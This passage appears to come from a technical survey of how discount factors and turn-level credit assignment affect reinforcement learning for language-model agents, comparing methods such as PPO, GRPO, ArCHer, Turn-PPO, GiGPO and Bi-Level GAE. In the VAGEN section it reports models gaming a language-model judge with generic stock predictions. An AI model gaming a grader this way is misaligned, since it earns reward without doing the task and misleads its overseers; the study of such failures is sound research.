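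How much to rely on the critic also depends on how many attempts go into each update. Averaging more attempts reduces noise but doesn't remove bias from the critic's mistakes. When Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, PPO with α = 0.1 fell behind GRPO at 1,024 attempts per update and was still behind at 4,096. At α = 0.1, the first token gets less than 0.005% of the final reward directly. With α = 0.5 or 1.5, PPO was level with GRPO at the largest batch size. VAPO relies on its critic even more, but it used 512 attempts per update, fewer than the 1,024 at which GRPO took the lead in these runs. Some newer recipes give the outcome more direct weight. *Li²SAO* (2026), for example, uses γ = 1, a critic λ of 1 and α = 1.5 for the policy, so the first token gets about half of the final reward directly.

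Even a critic trained with λ = 1 may be poor at passing credit back. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated how the chance of success changed during a response by sampling many continuations from different points, then checked whether a standard critic predicted the direction of each change. The critic was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than guessing. Sampling error could have lowered these scores, but in a separate test with a fixed policy, standard critics reached only about 51% even on the more clearly measured changes.

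Wang and colleagues redesigned the critic to build its prediction from a separate contribution at each token. With the fixed policy, this raised its directional accuracy on those clearer changes to 53.9%. In full training runs, the new critic improved average mathematics scores by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one, with γ = 1 throughout.

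## Experiments on multi-turn tasks: changing the discount between turns

A discount between turns can change which actions an agent takes as well as how much it writes. This helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Lower values of γ led one model to learn an efficient guessing strategy and helped another improve its code over many revisions. On longer tasks with tools, a mild discount lowered task completion by as much as 17 percentage points. Much of the variation in results comes from differences in the tasks and in how each method assigns credit for rewards.

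### Guessing a number

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each wrong guess, the environment indicates whether the number is higher or lower. Instead of GRPO, they used their own algorithm, which standardizes turn returns across the batch, and they tried several values of γ.

Lower between-turn discount factors led to fewer turns. The average number of turns approached log₂ 50, or about 5.6, which Liu and colleagues give as the optimum for binary search, where each guess halves the remaining range. The exact optimum is lower. Binary search needs at most 6 guesses and averages 4.86, because some guesses hit the number early.

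In an example game at γ = 0.999, the model repeated a guess and used up all 10 guesses without finding the number. At γ = 0.9, the model guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, which left 22 as the only possibility.

A lower γ gives the player more incentive to guess efficiently. Suppose a correct guess gives a reward of 1, nothing else is rewarded and there is no limit on guesses. A player who picks at random from the remaining range needs 6.18 guesses on average, about 1.3 more than one who halves the range perfectly. At γ = 0.999, halving has an expected return only about 0.001 higher than random picking. At γ = 0.9, the expected returns are 0.67 for halving and 0.60 for random picking, a gap more than 50 times as large.

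A very low γ would remove the incentive again. At γ = 0 there is no reason to start with 25 instead of 14, because every first guess has a 1 in 50 chance of being right and halving the range helps only in later turns. The discount that suits this game is therefore low enough to make speed matter but high enough to give weight to the next few guesses.

The model trained at γ = 0.999 did not learn the best policy for that objective. Halving always finishes within 10 guesses, so it earns the maximum return even at γ = 1, where it ties with slower strategies that also finish in time. The model did worse than any of these, which suggests that the lower γ also made a good strategy easier to learn.

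This result comes from one small model playing one game. Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.9 for games and for questions that the model answers with a search engine, but γ = 1 (no discounting) for the other tasks, including mathematics with a Python tool.

### Revising code for a fixed number of turns

A much lower discount worked well for writing GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B to write a kernel, read the test results and revise it. Each training attempt lasted four turns. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference program.

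One experiment compared two ways of calculating a turn's return, testing each at γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8. The first adds up the discounted scores from that turn onwards, and the second takes the largest of them.

Suppose the model writes a faulty draft, then a correct kernel at half the reference speed, then one at 1.5 times the reference speed, and finally breaks it. The four turns would get these returns:

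| Turn | Score | Sum, γ = 0.4 | Sum, γ = 0.8 | Maximum, γ = 0.4 | Maximum, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, faulty draft | 0 | 0.61 | 1.79 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 2, slow kernel | 0.8 | 1.52 | 2.24 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| 3, fast kernel | 1.8 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 4, broken kernel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the scores are summed with γ = 0.8, the slow kernel gets more credit than the fast one, and the faulty draft gets almost as much. At γ = 0.4, the fast kernel gets the most credit, though the draft still gets some for leading to something better.

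In tests with 16 parallel attempts of eight turns each, the model trained on the sum with γ = 0.4 improved the most from turn to turn, although it was behind in speed and correctness on the first turn. With fewer turns, the model trained on the maximum with γ = 0.8 did better. Baronio and colleagues chose the sum with γ = 0.4 for their final model.

The effective horizon at γ = 0.4 is only about 1.7 turns, and a score three turns away keeps 6.4% of its weight. The trained model still kept improving over eight turns, twice as many as it had in training, so the short horizon in the objective did not prevent progress over a longer period. The model could have done this without planning eight turns ahead, because it received new test results after every revision and could improve one step at a time.

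Baronio and colleagues also trained a version on single turns, without revisions. They let each model write 128 kernels per task, divided in different ways between parallel attempts and successive turns. The table gives the speed of the best kernel for each task relative to PyTorch, a standard software library, averaged over all tasks. Tasks with no correct kernel count as 0.

| Training | 128 attempts, 1 turn | 32 attempts, 4 turns | 16 attempts, 8 turns |
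|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn, γ = 0.4 | 0.65 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Single-turn | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| None (QwQ-32B) | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The single-turn model wrote slightly faster kernels when it had only one turn, and the multi-turn model wrote much faster ones when it could revise. With eight turns, both found a correct kernel for 82% of tasks, so the multi-turn model's advantage was in speed. The comparison supports training on revisions but does not isolate the effect of the discount, because the single-turn model also saw no feedback during training.

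The four settings did not include γ = 1, so the results give little evidence about it. Baronio and colleagues had earlier tried giving every turn the best score in its attempt, which applies no discount, but this ignored how much each turn contributed. They had also tried giving each turn only its own score, which is equivalent to γ = 0, but this did not reward poor drafts that led to fast kernels.

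### Longer tasks with tools

The main evidence against discounting comes from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A typical task is to move a wake-up alarm and switch off all the others. Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 90 such tasks, with up to 50 turns per attempt. Their method, ProCredit, reruns the task's acceptance checks after every turn. The reward for each turn is half the change in the fraction of checks passed, and completing the whole task adds 1.

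ProCredit adds two advantages. The first compares the total scores of whole attempts. The second compares the return from each turn with the average over all turns in all attempts at the same task. Ma and colleagues applied γ only to the second, so their experiment tests a partly discounted method.

They also tested GiGPO, a method that compares turns starting from the same state and uses γ = 0.95 by default. The table shows the percentage of 168 test tasks completed, as the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

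| Method | γ | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCredit | 0.95 | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 65.1 ± 7.4 |
| ProCredit | 1 | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |
| GiGPO | 0.95 | 64.5 ± 3.8 | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 57.0 ± 3.3 |
| GiGPO | 1 | 64.7 ± 5.1 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 74.4 ± 5.2 |
| GRPO | 1 | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |

At 4B, the differences between discounts are small enough that they could be due to chance. At 9B and 35B, removing the discount raised completion by 10 and 14 points respectively with ProCredit, and by 6 and 17 points with GiGPO. At 35B, this brought GiGPO from 18 points below GRPO to about level with it. Comparing methods at their default γ can therefore make an effect of the discount look like a difference between methods.

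Discounting also shortened attempts. At γ = 0.95, ProCredit's attempts were 9% shorter than GRPO's with the 4B model and 20% shorter with the 9B model, whereas at γ = 1 they were about as long as GRPO's. Ma and colleagues also broke the results down by task difficulty, measured by how often GRPO completed each task.

| Model and tasks | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Turns, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 |
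|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 15.5 | 18.4 | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| 4B, medium | 20.2 | 23.9 | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| 4B, hard | 29.3 | 33.7 | 17.9% | 20.2% |
| 9B, easy | 14.0 | 16.4 | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| 9B, medium | 18.0 | 21.5 | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| 9B, hard | 24.1 | 31.2 | 9.8% | 19.4% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removed steps that medium and hard tasks required, and that it barely affected success on easy ones. This fits the results for the 4B model. For the 9B model, success on hard tasks halved, but success on easy tasks also fell by almost 7 points.

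The drop in success rate on hard tasks was larger than a discount of 0.95 per turn would justify. The undiscounted 9B model took about 7 more turns than the discounted one, which would multiply the value of a success by roughly 0.95⁷, or 0.70. Its 19.4% success rate would then be worth about 13.5%, still more than the discounted model's 9.8%. This estimate is rough because it uses average lengths, but it suggests that the discounted model gave up too early even under its own discount.

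One likely reason is that brevity learned on easier tasks carried over to harder ones. When every attempt in a group succeeds, they all have the same total score, so ProCredit's undiscounted advantage is zero. The turn-level advantage is then the only training signal, and at γ = 0.95 it almost always favours the shortest attempt because discounting reduces the return of longer ones.

Ma and colleagues tested this by discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded.

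| Groups with γ = 0.95 | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |
| Only those where every attempt succeeded | 71.7% | 73.6% | 74.3% |
| None | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

At 9B and 35B, even this restricted discount lowered performance by more than 4 points. It rewarded brevity only on tasks that the model had just completed in every attempt, yet at 9B the average number of turns on hard test tasks fell from 31.2 to 28.1, and success on them fell from 19.4% to 15.4%. Prioritizing success within each group was therefore not enough to protect success on other tasks. Also discounting the remaining groups lowered performance further at all three sizes.

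### Smaller tests of γ

Ma and colleagues cite two papers as arguing that γ below 1 is incompatible with group-based training over multiple turns. One of them, GEM by Liu and colleagues, argues this only for GRPO applied to whole interactions. Kevin and GiGPO also compare attempts in groups, but they give each turn its own return and can use any γ.

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) tested γ in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* using PPO, which is not a group-based method. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on text adventures that take at least four actions to complete. With the other settings equal, the model won 78% of 100 new games at γ = 1 and 66% at γ = 0.99. With 100 games, this gap is suggestive but not conclusive.

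Their discount applied to every token, so for an action of 10 tokens it would amount to about 0.90 per turn, close to the value that worked well in the guessing game.

A mild discount seems to have worked best in experiments by Ding and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with code in at most three turns. Average accuracy on two tests was 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% at 1.

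The comparison between γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 may not isolate the effect of the discount. The method also gives partial rewards to failed attempts whose code resembles that of successful ones. The scores at γ = 1 are identical to those in another table for a run with neither the discount nor these partial rewards. If they come from the same run, the two settings differ in partial rewards as well as in γ. Without partial rewards, adding the discount lowered the average from 46.2% to 45.3%.

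Two other papers tested γ on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks:

- In *Back to the Definition* (2026), raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 increased success from 95.6% to 96.9%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, success rose from 76.3% to 81.0%. The paper's explanation is that a higher γ carries more of the final reward back to early steps. The comparison stops short of γ = 1.
- *GAGPO* (2026) reports a "substantial degradation" when γ rose to 1 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and attributes it to noise in the credit estimates.

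These two results are compatible if the best discount factor for ALFWorld is slightly below 1. But the *GAGPO* result conflicts with any general rule that undiscounted training is best for agents.

Some methods use a similar factor for a different purpose. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) discounts by distance in a graph instead of by the number of turns. It recommends values of 0.1 to 0.4 and finds that performance changes only mildly with the choice. These values are not comparable with a discount on later rewards.

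*TCPO* (Liao, Chen and Tang, 2026) standardizes the credit for each turn, then multiplies the credit for turn k by γᵏ⁻¹. Later turns therefore influence the update less, whereas an ordinary discount on a final reward gives earlier turns less credit. The exact gradient of a discounted objective contains the same factor, but TCPO uses it without discounting later rewards.

TCPO also shows that a model can learn to finish sooner without a discount on later rewards. In training, every attempt ran for a fixed number of turns, even after a correct answer. The method gave credit for improving on the best earlier score and penalized spoiling a correct answer. On a set of programming problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 1.27 turns in its successful attempts, compared with 1.61 after ordinary GRPO. It also solved slightly more problems.

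### Why the results disagree

The results may conflict because the experiments differ in whether extra turns are useful, whether rewards arrive on every turn, and how the algorithm normalizes credit.

| Experiment | Extra turns | Rewards | Reference for a turn's credit | Better γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, number game | Mostly wasted | Mainly for the correct guess | All turns in the batch | 0.9 over 0.999 |
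| Baronio and colleagues, GPU code | Fixed number | Full score every turn | All turns for the same task | 0.4 over 0.8, for the sum |
| Ma and colleagues, apps | Often needed | Progress, plus final success | All turns for the same task | 1 over 0.95 |
| Wang and Ammanabrolu, text adventures | Some slack helps | Final success | Critic's prediction | 1 over 0.99 per token |

The number game and AppWorld differ in how useful extra turns are. A player who halves the range with each guess gains nothing from additional guesses, so a preference for speed does no harm. On AppWorld, the model may need extra turns to look up information or correct a mistake. Wang and Ammanabrolu found a similar need in software repair, where raising both the context length and the limit on tool calls (from 10 to 40) increased a trained model's success from 3% to 22% on a test of only 25 problems.

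This difference cannot explain the result for GPU code, because every attempt had the same number of turns and the discount couldn't encourage the model to stop early. The timing of rewards is a better explanation. If a kernel stays fast through three more revisions, its full score is counted four times, so an undiscounted sum gives early turns large returns partly because more scores follow them. ProCredit rewards progress only when it changes, so an alarm that stays correctly set adds no further reward. The total progress reward never exceeds 0.5.

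Normalization makes the timing matter more. If every kernel in a four-turn attempt scores 1, the turns have returns of 4, 3, 2 and 1 at γ = 1, although all four kernels are equally good. At γ = 0.4, the returns are 1.62, 1.56, 1.40 and 1, which are much closer together.

When the only reward comes at the end, every turn of a successful attempt has the same return at γ = 1, and a lower γ gives later turns higher returns than earlier ones.

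If the algorithm compares all these returns with one average, turns gain or lose credit because of their position. The effect cancels out on average, but with only 8 or 16 attempts per task it adds noise. A low γ reduces this noise when every turn receives a full score, while γ = 1 removes it when the only reward comes at the end of a successful attempt. This explanation fits the results for GPU code and AppWorld, but none of the experiments tests it directly.

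Normalization can also change the number of turns when γ stays the same. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with a Python tool, and it did not learn to use the tool when rewards were 0 and 1 and returns were not standardized. Wrong answers had a return of 0, so training did not discourage them. Standardizing the returns solved the problem. Scoring wrong answers −1 did not help in mathematics, and it led to too many searches on a question-answering task.

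On AppWorld, ProCredit and GiGPO both did better without a discount, with 9B and 35B models. The two methods used the same progress rewards but compared each turn with different references, so this difference in normalization did not determine which discount was better.

The three differences also do not explain the effect of model size. Ma and colleagues used the same tasks, rewards and normalization for every model size, but removing the discount from ProCredit improved results by 3 points at 4B, 10 at 9B and 14 at 35B. The 9B model shortened its attempts on hard tasks by 23% and the 4B model by 13%, so the same γ affected the 9B model's behaviour more. A discount that works for a small model may therefore be too strong for a larger one on the same tasks.

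## Comparisons of methods: separate discounts for turns and tokens

Several methods use one rule to pass credit from a later turn to an earlier one and another rule to share credit among the tokens of a turn, so a discount between turns doesn't have to apply within them. Suppose an episode has two turns of three tokens each, and the only reward is 1 at the end. The table shows the return at each token.

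| Discount | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 per token | 0.59, 0.66, 0.73 | 0.81, 0.90, 1 |
| 0.9 per turn, none per token | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 1, 1, 1 |

If the first turn grew to 30 tokens, its first token would have a return of only 0.03 with the per-token discount, but still 0.9 with the per-turn discount.

### Actions that last several steps

A *semi-Markov decision process* is a decision problem in which actions can take different amounts of time. If action a lasts for d units of time and leads to state s′, its value is

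Q(s, a) = E[R + γᵈ V(s′)]

R is the reward earned during the action, discounted back to the moment the action began. An ordinary MDP is the special case where d is always 1.

When a turn is the action, there are at least three ways to measure d. Counting every turn as 1 gives a factor of γ per turn. Counting the turn's m tokens gives γᵐ. Measuring elapsed time gives γ to the power of the number of seconds, including the time that tools take to reply. The mathematics works equally well for all three, so the choice depends on which kind of delay the developers want to discourage. Suppose three plans for fixing a bug are equally reliable:

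| Plan | Turns | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason at length, then edit | 2 | 4,000 | 90 seconds |
| Make many quick checks | 8 | 800 | 60 seconds |
| Run the full test suite | 3 | 600 | 10 minutes |

Discounting per turn favours the first plan, per second the second, and per token the third. In OpenAI's Dota 2 system, every step took the same time, so discounting by steps or by seconds was equivalent. These discounts differ for a language model because a turn can be one word or thousands of tokens, and a tool can reply at once or after an hour. Another drawback of discounting by elapsed time is that the same behaviour would earn a higher return on faster hardware.

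Whether an action is a token or a turn is a separate choice from whether delay is measured in tokens or turns. A critic that evaluates whole turns could still discount by tokens, using γᵐ for a turn of m tokens. The methods below instead use a constant factor per turn, which treats the problem as an ordinary MDP over turns, so the length of a turn does not affect the discount.

### ArCHer: a critic for turns and a policy for tokens

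Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, trained language-model agents with two learning algorithms at once, one over turns and one over tokens. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts tasks, and the system stores every turn, keeping those from earlier versions of the model.
2. A first critic, Q, learns to predict the return after a particular turn. Its target is the reward for that turn plus γ times the second critic's value for the next state.
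3. A second critic, V, learns the average of Q over the turns that the current model would write in a given state.
4. The model writes new turns from stored states, and every token in a turn gets the advantage Q − V.

The discount appears only in the second step, so it applies once per turn. The fourth step requires no interaction with the environment because the critics score the new turns. An optional addition predicts the advantage from a partly written turn and subtracts this prediction to reduce noise. This addition uses a discount of 1 within the turn.

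Zhou and colleagues set γ to 0.98 for a text-based detective game, 0.95 for three guessing tasks and 0.9 for the WebShop shopping task. These values give effective horizons of 50, 20 and 10 turns. In Twenty Questions, one of the guessing tasks, the model gets −1 for each turn without a correct guess and 0 for a correct one. This reward encourages speed, but the discount weakens the incentive by shrinking later penalties. At the first turn, the −1 for a 15th turn without a correct guess is discounted to −0.49.

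With GPT-2, a model of about 100 million parameters, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach an average return of −17 on Twenty Questions, while token-level PPO needed more than 100,000. The paper bases its claim of a hundredfold gain in efficiency on this comparison. Much of the gain could come from ArCHer's reuse of stored data, since PPO discards its data after each update.

The two methods also had very different horizons in this comparison. The PPO baseline used 0.95 for both γ and λ. If its discount applied to each token, as is usual in token-level PPO, a six-token question such as "Is the object a mammal?" would have a discount factor of about 0.74. PPO's effective horizon would then be about 4 questions, compared with 20 for ArCHer.

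In the paper's theory, Zhou and colleagues make a fairer comparison by matching the discounts. They pad short turns so that every turn has L tokens, and a one-word question counts as many tokens as the longest possible one. With L = 64, γ = 0.95 per turn becomes about 0.9992 per token. The per-turn and per-token versions then give every policy the same value, apart from a constant factor that arises because the reward comes at a turn's last token.

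With matched discounts, the theorem bounds the error in each critic's advantage estimates. The bound for a token-level critic is larger by a factor of γ√L, or 7.6 in this example, because errors build up as the critic passes predictions from token to token. This supports evaluating whole turns even when the objective stays the same. However, the theorem compares worst-case bounds under assumptions about the critic and the data, so real critics could differ by much less.

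The discount cannot explain ArCHer's advantage over CHAI, an earlier method, because CHAI used the same γ as ArCHer on each task. CHAI also has a critic over turns, but its policy stays fixed and the critic chooses the best of five candidate turns. CHAI often improved faster at first, but ArCHer finished ahead on all four of the harder tasks, most plausibly because it trains its policy.

### Turn-PPO: one backward pass over turns

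Turn-PPO, from Li and colleagues, replaces ArCHer's pair of critics with a single critic that predicts the return from the full history before each turn. The algorithm then applies GAE backwards over the turns, with one γ and one λ, and gives every token in a turn that turn's advantage.

Li and colleagues varied γ and λ separately on WebShop, using Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning enabled, and recommend γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. An attempt at WebShop has about 10 turns, so γ = 0.99 leaves the first turn with at least 91% of the final reward. λ has a larger effect on credit, and together the two settings reduce the final reward's direct weight in the first turn's advantage to about 35%, with the critic supplying the rest.

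One argument is that γ and λ must both be 1 in token-level PPO, because even a tiny reduction would leave early tokens with almost no credit. This is true for values such as 0.99, but γ = 0.9999 would leave 82% of the reward after 2,000 tokens, and the earlier experiments with λ showed that token-level methods can work well with values slightly below 1. The practical advantage of working with turns is that ordinary settings such as 0.95 or 0.99 produce moderate discounts.

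| Task and model | GRPO | PPO over tokens | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The figures are average rewards. Turn-PPO's lead over token-level PPO was much larger on Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can be irreversible.

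Turn-PPO also changes how PPO limits each update. Ordinary PPO stops a token from contributing once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the update. Turn-PPO applies this test to the whole turn, so all its tokens stop contributing at once. In the Sokoban runs, turns exceeded the limit much more often than individual tokens did, and Li and colleagues credit this with making training smoother. The gains over token-level PPO could therefore come from the critic, this limit or the changes to γ and λ.

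### Bi-Level GAE: a second pass over the tokens

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, trained models that act on images as well as text. Their method, Bi-Level GAE, first makes a backward pass over the turns and then another over the tokens of each turn. The first pass computes

δₜ = rₜ + γ_turn · V(after turn t+1) − V(after turn t)

Aₜ = δₜ + γ_turn · λ_turn · Aₜ₊₁

Here "after turn t" means after the model has written the turn but before the environment replies. The second pass uses its own γ_token and λ_token. It starts at the turn's last token, adds Aₜ to that token's error, and carries the sum back to the first token. It includes a KL penalty at each token.

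The two-turn example shows how the methods differ. Suppose the chance of success is 40% before the first turn, stays at 40% after its first token, then rises to 60% and 70% after the next two. The second turn succeeds. With a discount of 0.9 per turn and perfect critics, the tokens of the first turn get these advantages:

| Method | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArCHer | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
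| Turn-PPO, λ = 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Bi-Level GAE, both λ = 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

ArCHer credits the turn with raising the expected return from 0.36 to 0.63. At λ = 1, Turn-PPO subtracts 0.36 from the attempt's actual return of 0.9. Bi-Level GAE starts from the same 0.9 but subtracts the value just before each token, which has risen to 0.54 by the third token.

These token-level differences are useful only if the critic can accurately estimate the value of unfinished turns. In the TPPO experiments, ordinary critics gave poor value estimates for unfinished responses.

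The settings for the VAGEN experiments list γ_token = 1 and give no value for γ_turn. With γ_token = 1, both passes estimate the same return. A lower value would make them inconsistent, because the credit for a turn's first token would shrink with the length of that turn but not with the length of later turns, which doesn't correspond to any single measure of delay.

Wang and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model on five tasks, including Sokoban, robot manipulation and redrawing a picture in code. The average score rose from 0.76 with ordinary GAE to 0.82 with the full method, and the Sokoban score rose from 0.61 to 0.79. But the full method also rewarded the model for correctly describing the current state and predicting the next one, as judged by another language model.

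Three comparisons come closer to testing Bi-Level GAE alone. The redrawing task didn't use the extra reward, and its score rose only from 0.78 to 0.79. With free-form reasoning instead of structured descriptions, Bi-Level GAE raised success from 39% to 62% on one task and left it at 43% on Sokoban. Without the extra reward, Bi-Level GAE's training curves showed large but inconsistent gains, and some runs became unstable when rewards within the episode were sparse or inaccurate.

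Even these tests don't isolate the effect of the two-level discount, because the baseline puts the sum of all task rewards on the attempt's last token, whereas Bi-Level GAE gives each turn its own reward. The attempts were also too short for the discount to have much effect. Sokoban attempts lasted at most three turns and redrawing attempts at most two, so even γ_turn = 0.9 would leave the first turn with at least 81% of a final reward in Sokoban and 90% in redrawing.

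Turn-level credit can also make a flawed reward more harmful. Wang and colleagues found that models trained with Bi-Level GAE were especially likely to exploit the judge with stock phrases that suited many states. On a grid-navigation task, a model learned to predict "The player will be at the position of the gift" wherever the player was.

These experiments also raise doubts about giving every token in a turn the same advantage. A different turn-level version of PPO averaged 0.55 across the five tasks, compared with 0.76 for PPO with token-level GAE. Most of the gap came from Sokoban (0.38 against 0.61) and robot manipulation (0.25 against 0.91). Li and colleagues had found that the turn-level method did better on Sokoban, so implementation and task details probably matter as much as whether the critic works with turns or tokens.

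### GiGPO and its successors: comparing turns from the same state

GiGPO gives turns separate credit without a critic. It looks for moments in different attempts when the model received the same observation, then compares the discounted returns that followed. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula as

credit for a turn = (attempt's advantage) + ω · (turn's advantage)

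The attempt's advantage compares the attempt's total, undiscounted reward with those of other attempts at the same task, as in GRPO. The turn's advantage compares the turn's discounted return with those of other turns that started from the same observation. The weight ω is fixed. Every token in a turn gets the same credit, so the method discounts between turns but not within them.

Suppose three attempts reach the same search page in an online shop. One buys the right item two turns later, another six turns later, and the third fails. At GiGPO's default of γ = 0.95, their returns are 0.90, 0.74 and 0. After standardization, the turn advantages are about +0.91, +0.48 and −1.39. At γ = 1, they are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. The discount therefore gives the quicker route a larger advantage, while both successes stay well above the failure.

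If only the two successful attempts had reached the page, γ = 0.95 would give them advantages of +1 and −1, and γ = 1 would give both 0. Standardization magnifies small differences in length here, as it does in GRPO. This may help explain why removing GiGPO's discount helped so much on AppWorld.

The same observation can follow different histories. Two attempts may reach the same shop page after the model has learned different things about the products, so their later returns are not fully comparable. HGPO therefore groups turns by how much of their recent history matches.

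GACA, the method that *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* introduces, keeps GiGPO's groups but changes the weight on each kind of advantage from turn to turn. It measures how surprising each response was, using the average negative log-probability of its tokens, and divides this by the average for the whole attempt to get a score c. The credit is then

(1 − w) · (attempt's advantage) + w · (turn's advantage), where w = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

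A response of average surprise gets w = 0.75, and one at least twice as surprising gets w = 1. The reasoning is that a surprising response is more likely to involve a real choice between actions, where comparing individual turns is most useful. Only the turn's advantage includes a discount, so GACA also discounts surprising turns more heavily than routine ones.

The table shows success rates on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop. The models have 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

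| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, original tests | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, original tests | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| GiGPO, updated software | 93.3% | 95.6% | 73.2% | 77.8% |
| HGPO, updated software | 94.9% | 96.0% | 78.1% | 79.3% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

GiGPO's ALFWorld score with the 1.5B model rose by 6.6 points between the original and updated tests, more than three times GACA's lead over HGPO. In the updated tests, HGPO beat GiGPO on ALFWorld by 1.6 points with the 1.5B model and by only 0.3 points with the 7B model. The updated WebShop tests also allowed 30 steps, compared with 15 for GACA. GACA's ALFWorld score with the 1.5B model comes from the best checkpoint in a single run of 300 updates. Halfway through that run, the success rate was 92.2%.

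The ablations on the smaller model are more informative because they use the same training setup. Success was 85.9% with only the attempt's advantage and 84.6% with only the turn's. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%, and GACA's varying weights reached 96.9%. Randomly reassigning those weights among the turns of each attempt reduced success to 88.5%, below the 92.4% reached with a fixed weight of 0.75. These results support mixing the two kinds of credit and suggest that it matters which turns get which weights.

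Moving w from 0 to 1 replaces an undiscounted return with a discounted one, and it also replaces a comparison of whole attempts with a comparison of turns from the same observation. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of the discount. Testing the same mixtures at γ = 1 would separate the two effects.

### Turn rewards without a separate turn discount

A discount can also apply to advantages instead of rewards. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, used this approach in a method called MT-GRPO. At each turn before the last, it samples several actions from the same state and standardizes their rewards. For an attempt with K turns, the credit for turn k is

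Aₖ + αAₖ₊₁ + … + αᴷ⁻ᵏ A_final

A_final is the advantage from the final outcome, and α, between 0 and 1, acts as the discount. Every token in the turn gets the same credit.

Standardizing the rewards before adding them up changes how much each one counts. If a tool call can earn at most 0.2 and a correct answer earns 1, ordinary returns depend mostly on the answer. After standardization, both rewards have the same typical size. Suppose α is 0.9 and a two-turn attempt has a tool call one standard deviation above average and an answer one standard deviation below. The first turn then gets 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 and the second gets −1. GRPO would give both turns the same credit, based on their combined reward.

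Wei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to call a search tool once and then answer a question. With MT-GRPO, which assigns rewards to individual turns, the model's answers exactly matched the correct ones 50.1% of the time, compared with 33.5% for GRPO trained on the sum of the same kinds of reward. GRPO rewarded only for the outcome scored 0% and earned no reward for using the tool. The gain over GRPO with summed rewards shows that assigning rewards to individual turns helped, though both methods were tested only on two-turn episodes.

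MT-GRPO is impractical for long episodes because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of turns. For longer search tasks, Wei and colleagues used MT-PPO, which is PPO with one γ for all tokens and an added reward at the last token of each turn. MT-PPO averaged 44.7% exact matches on seven question-answering datasets, compared with 43.2% for PPO with only a final reward. It also had the highest success rate in their Sokoban tests. These tests used a small grid and a three-turn limit, as the VAGEN experiments did.

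MT-PPO has no separate discount for turns. Its results therefore suggest that much of the benefit of two-level methods could come from giving each turn its own reward.

### What changed along with the discount

Most comparisons between these methods and their baselines change several things at once.

| Comparison | Result | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| ArCHer and PPO over tokens | Under 1,000 samples, against over 100,000 | Critic, reuse of old data, λ |
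| Turn-PPO and PPO over tokens | Sokoban reward of 2.29, against 1.93, at 3B | Critic, limit on updates, λ |
| VAGEN's full method and its baseline | Average score of 0.82, against 0.76 | Extra reward, placement of rewards |
| GiGPO and GRPO | 86.7% on ALFWorld, against 72.8%, at 1.5B | Comparison of turns from the same state |
| MT-GRPO and GRPO with combined rewards | 50.1% exact matches, against 33.5% | Placement and scaling of rewards |

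The tests of γ within Turn-PPO and GiGPO avoid this problem because they keep the rest of the method fixed. They measure the effect of a stronger or weaker discount between turns, but they don't test whether a discount should depend on turns or tokens, since both methods always count each turn as one step.

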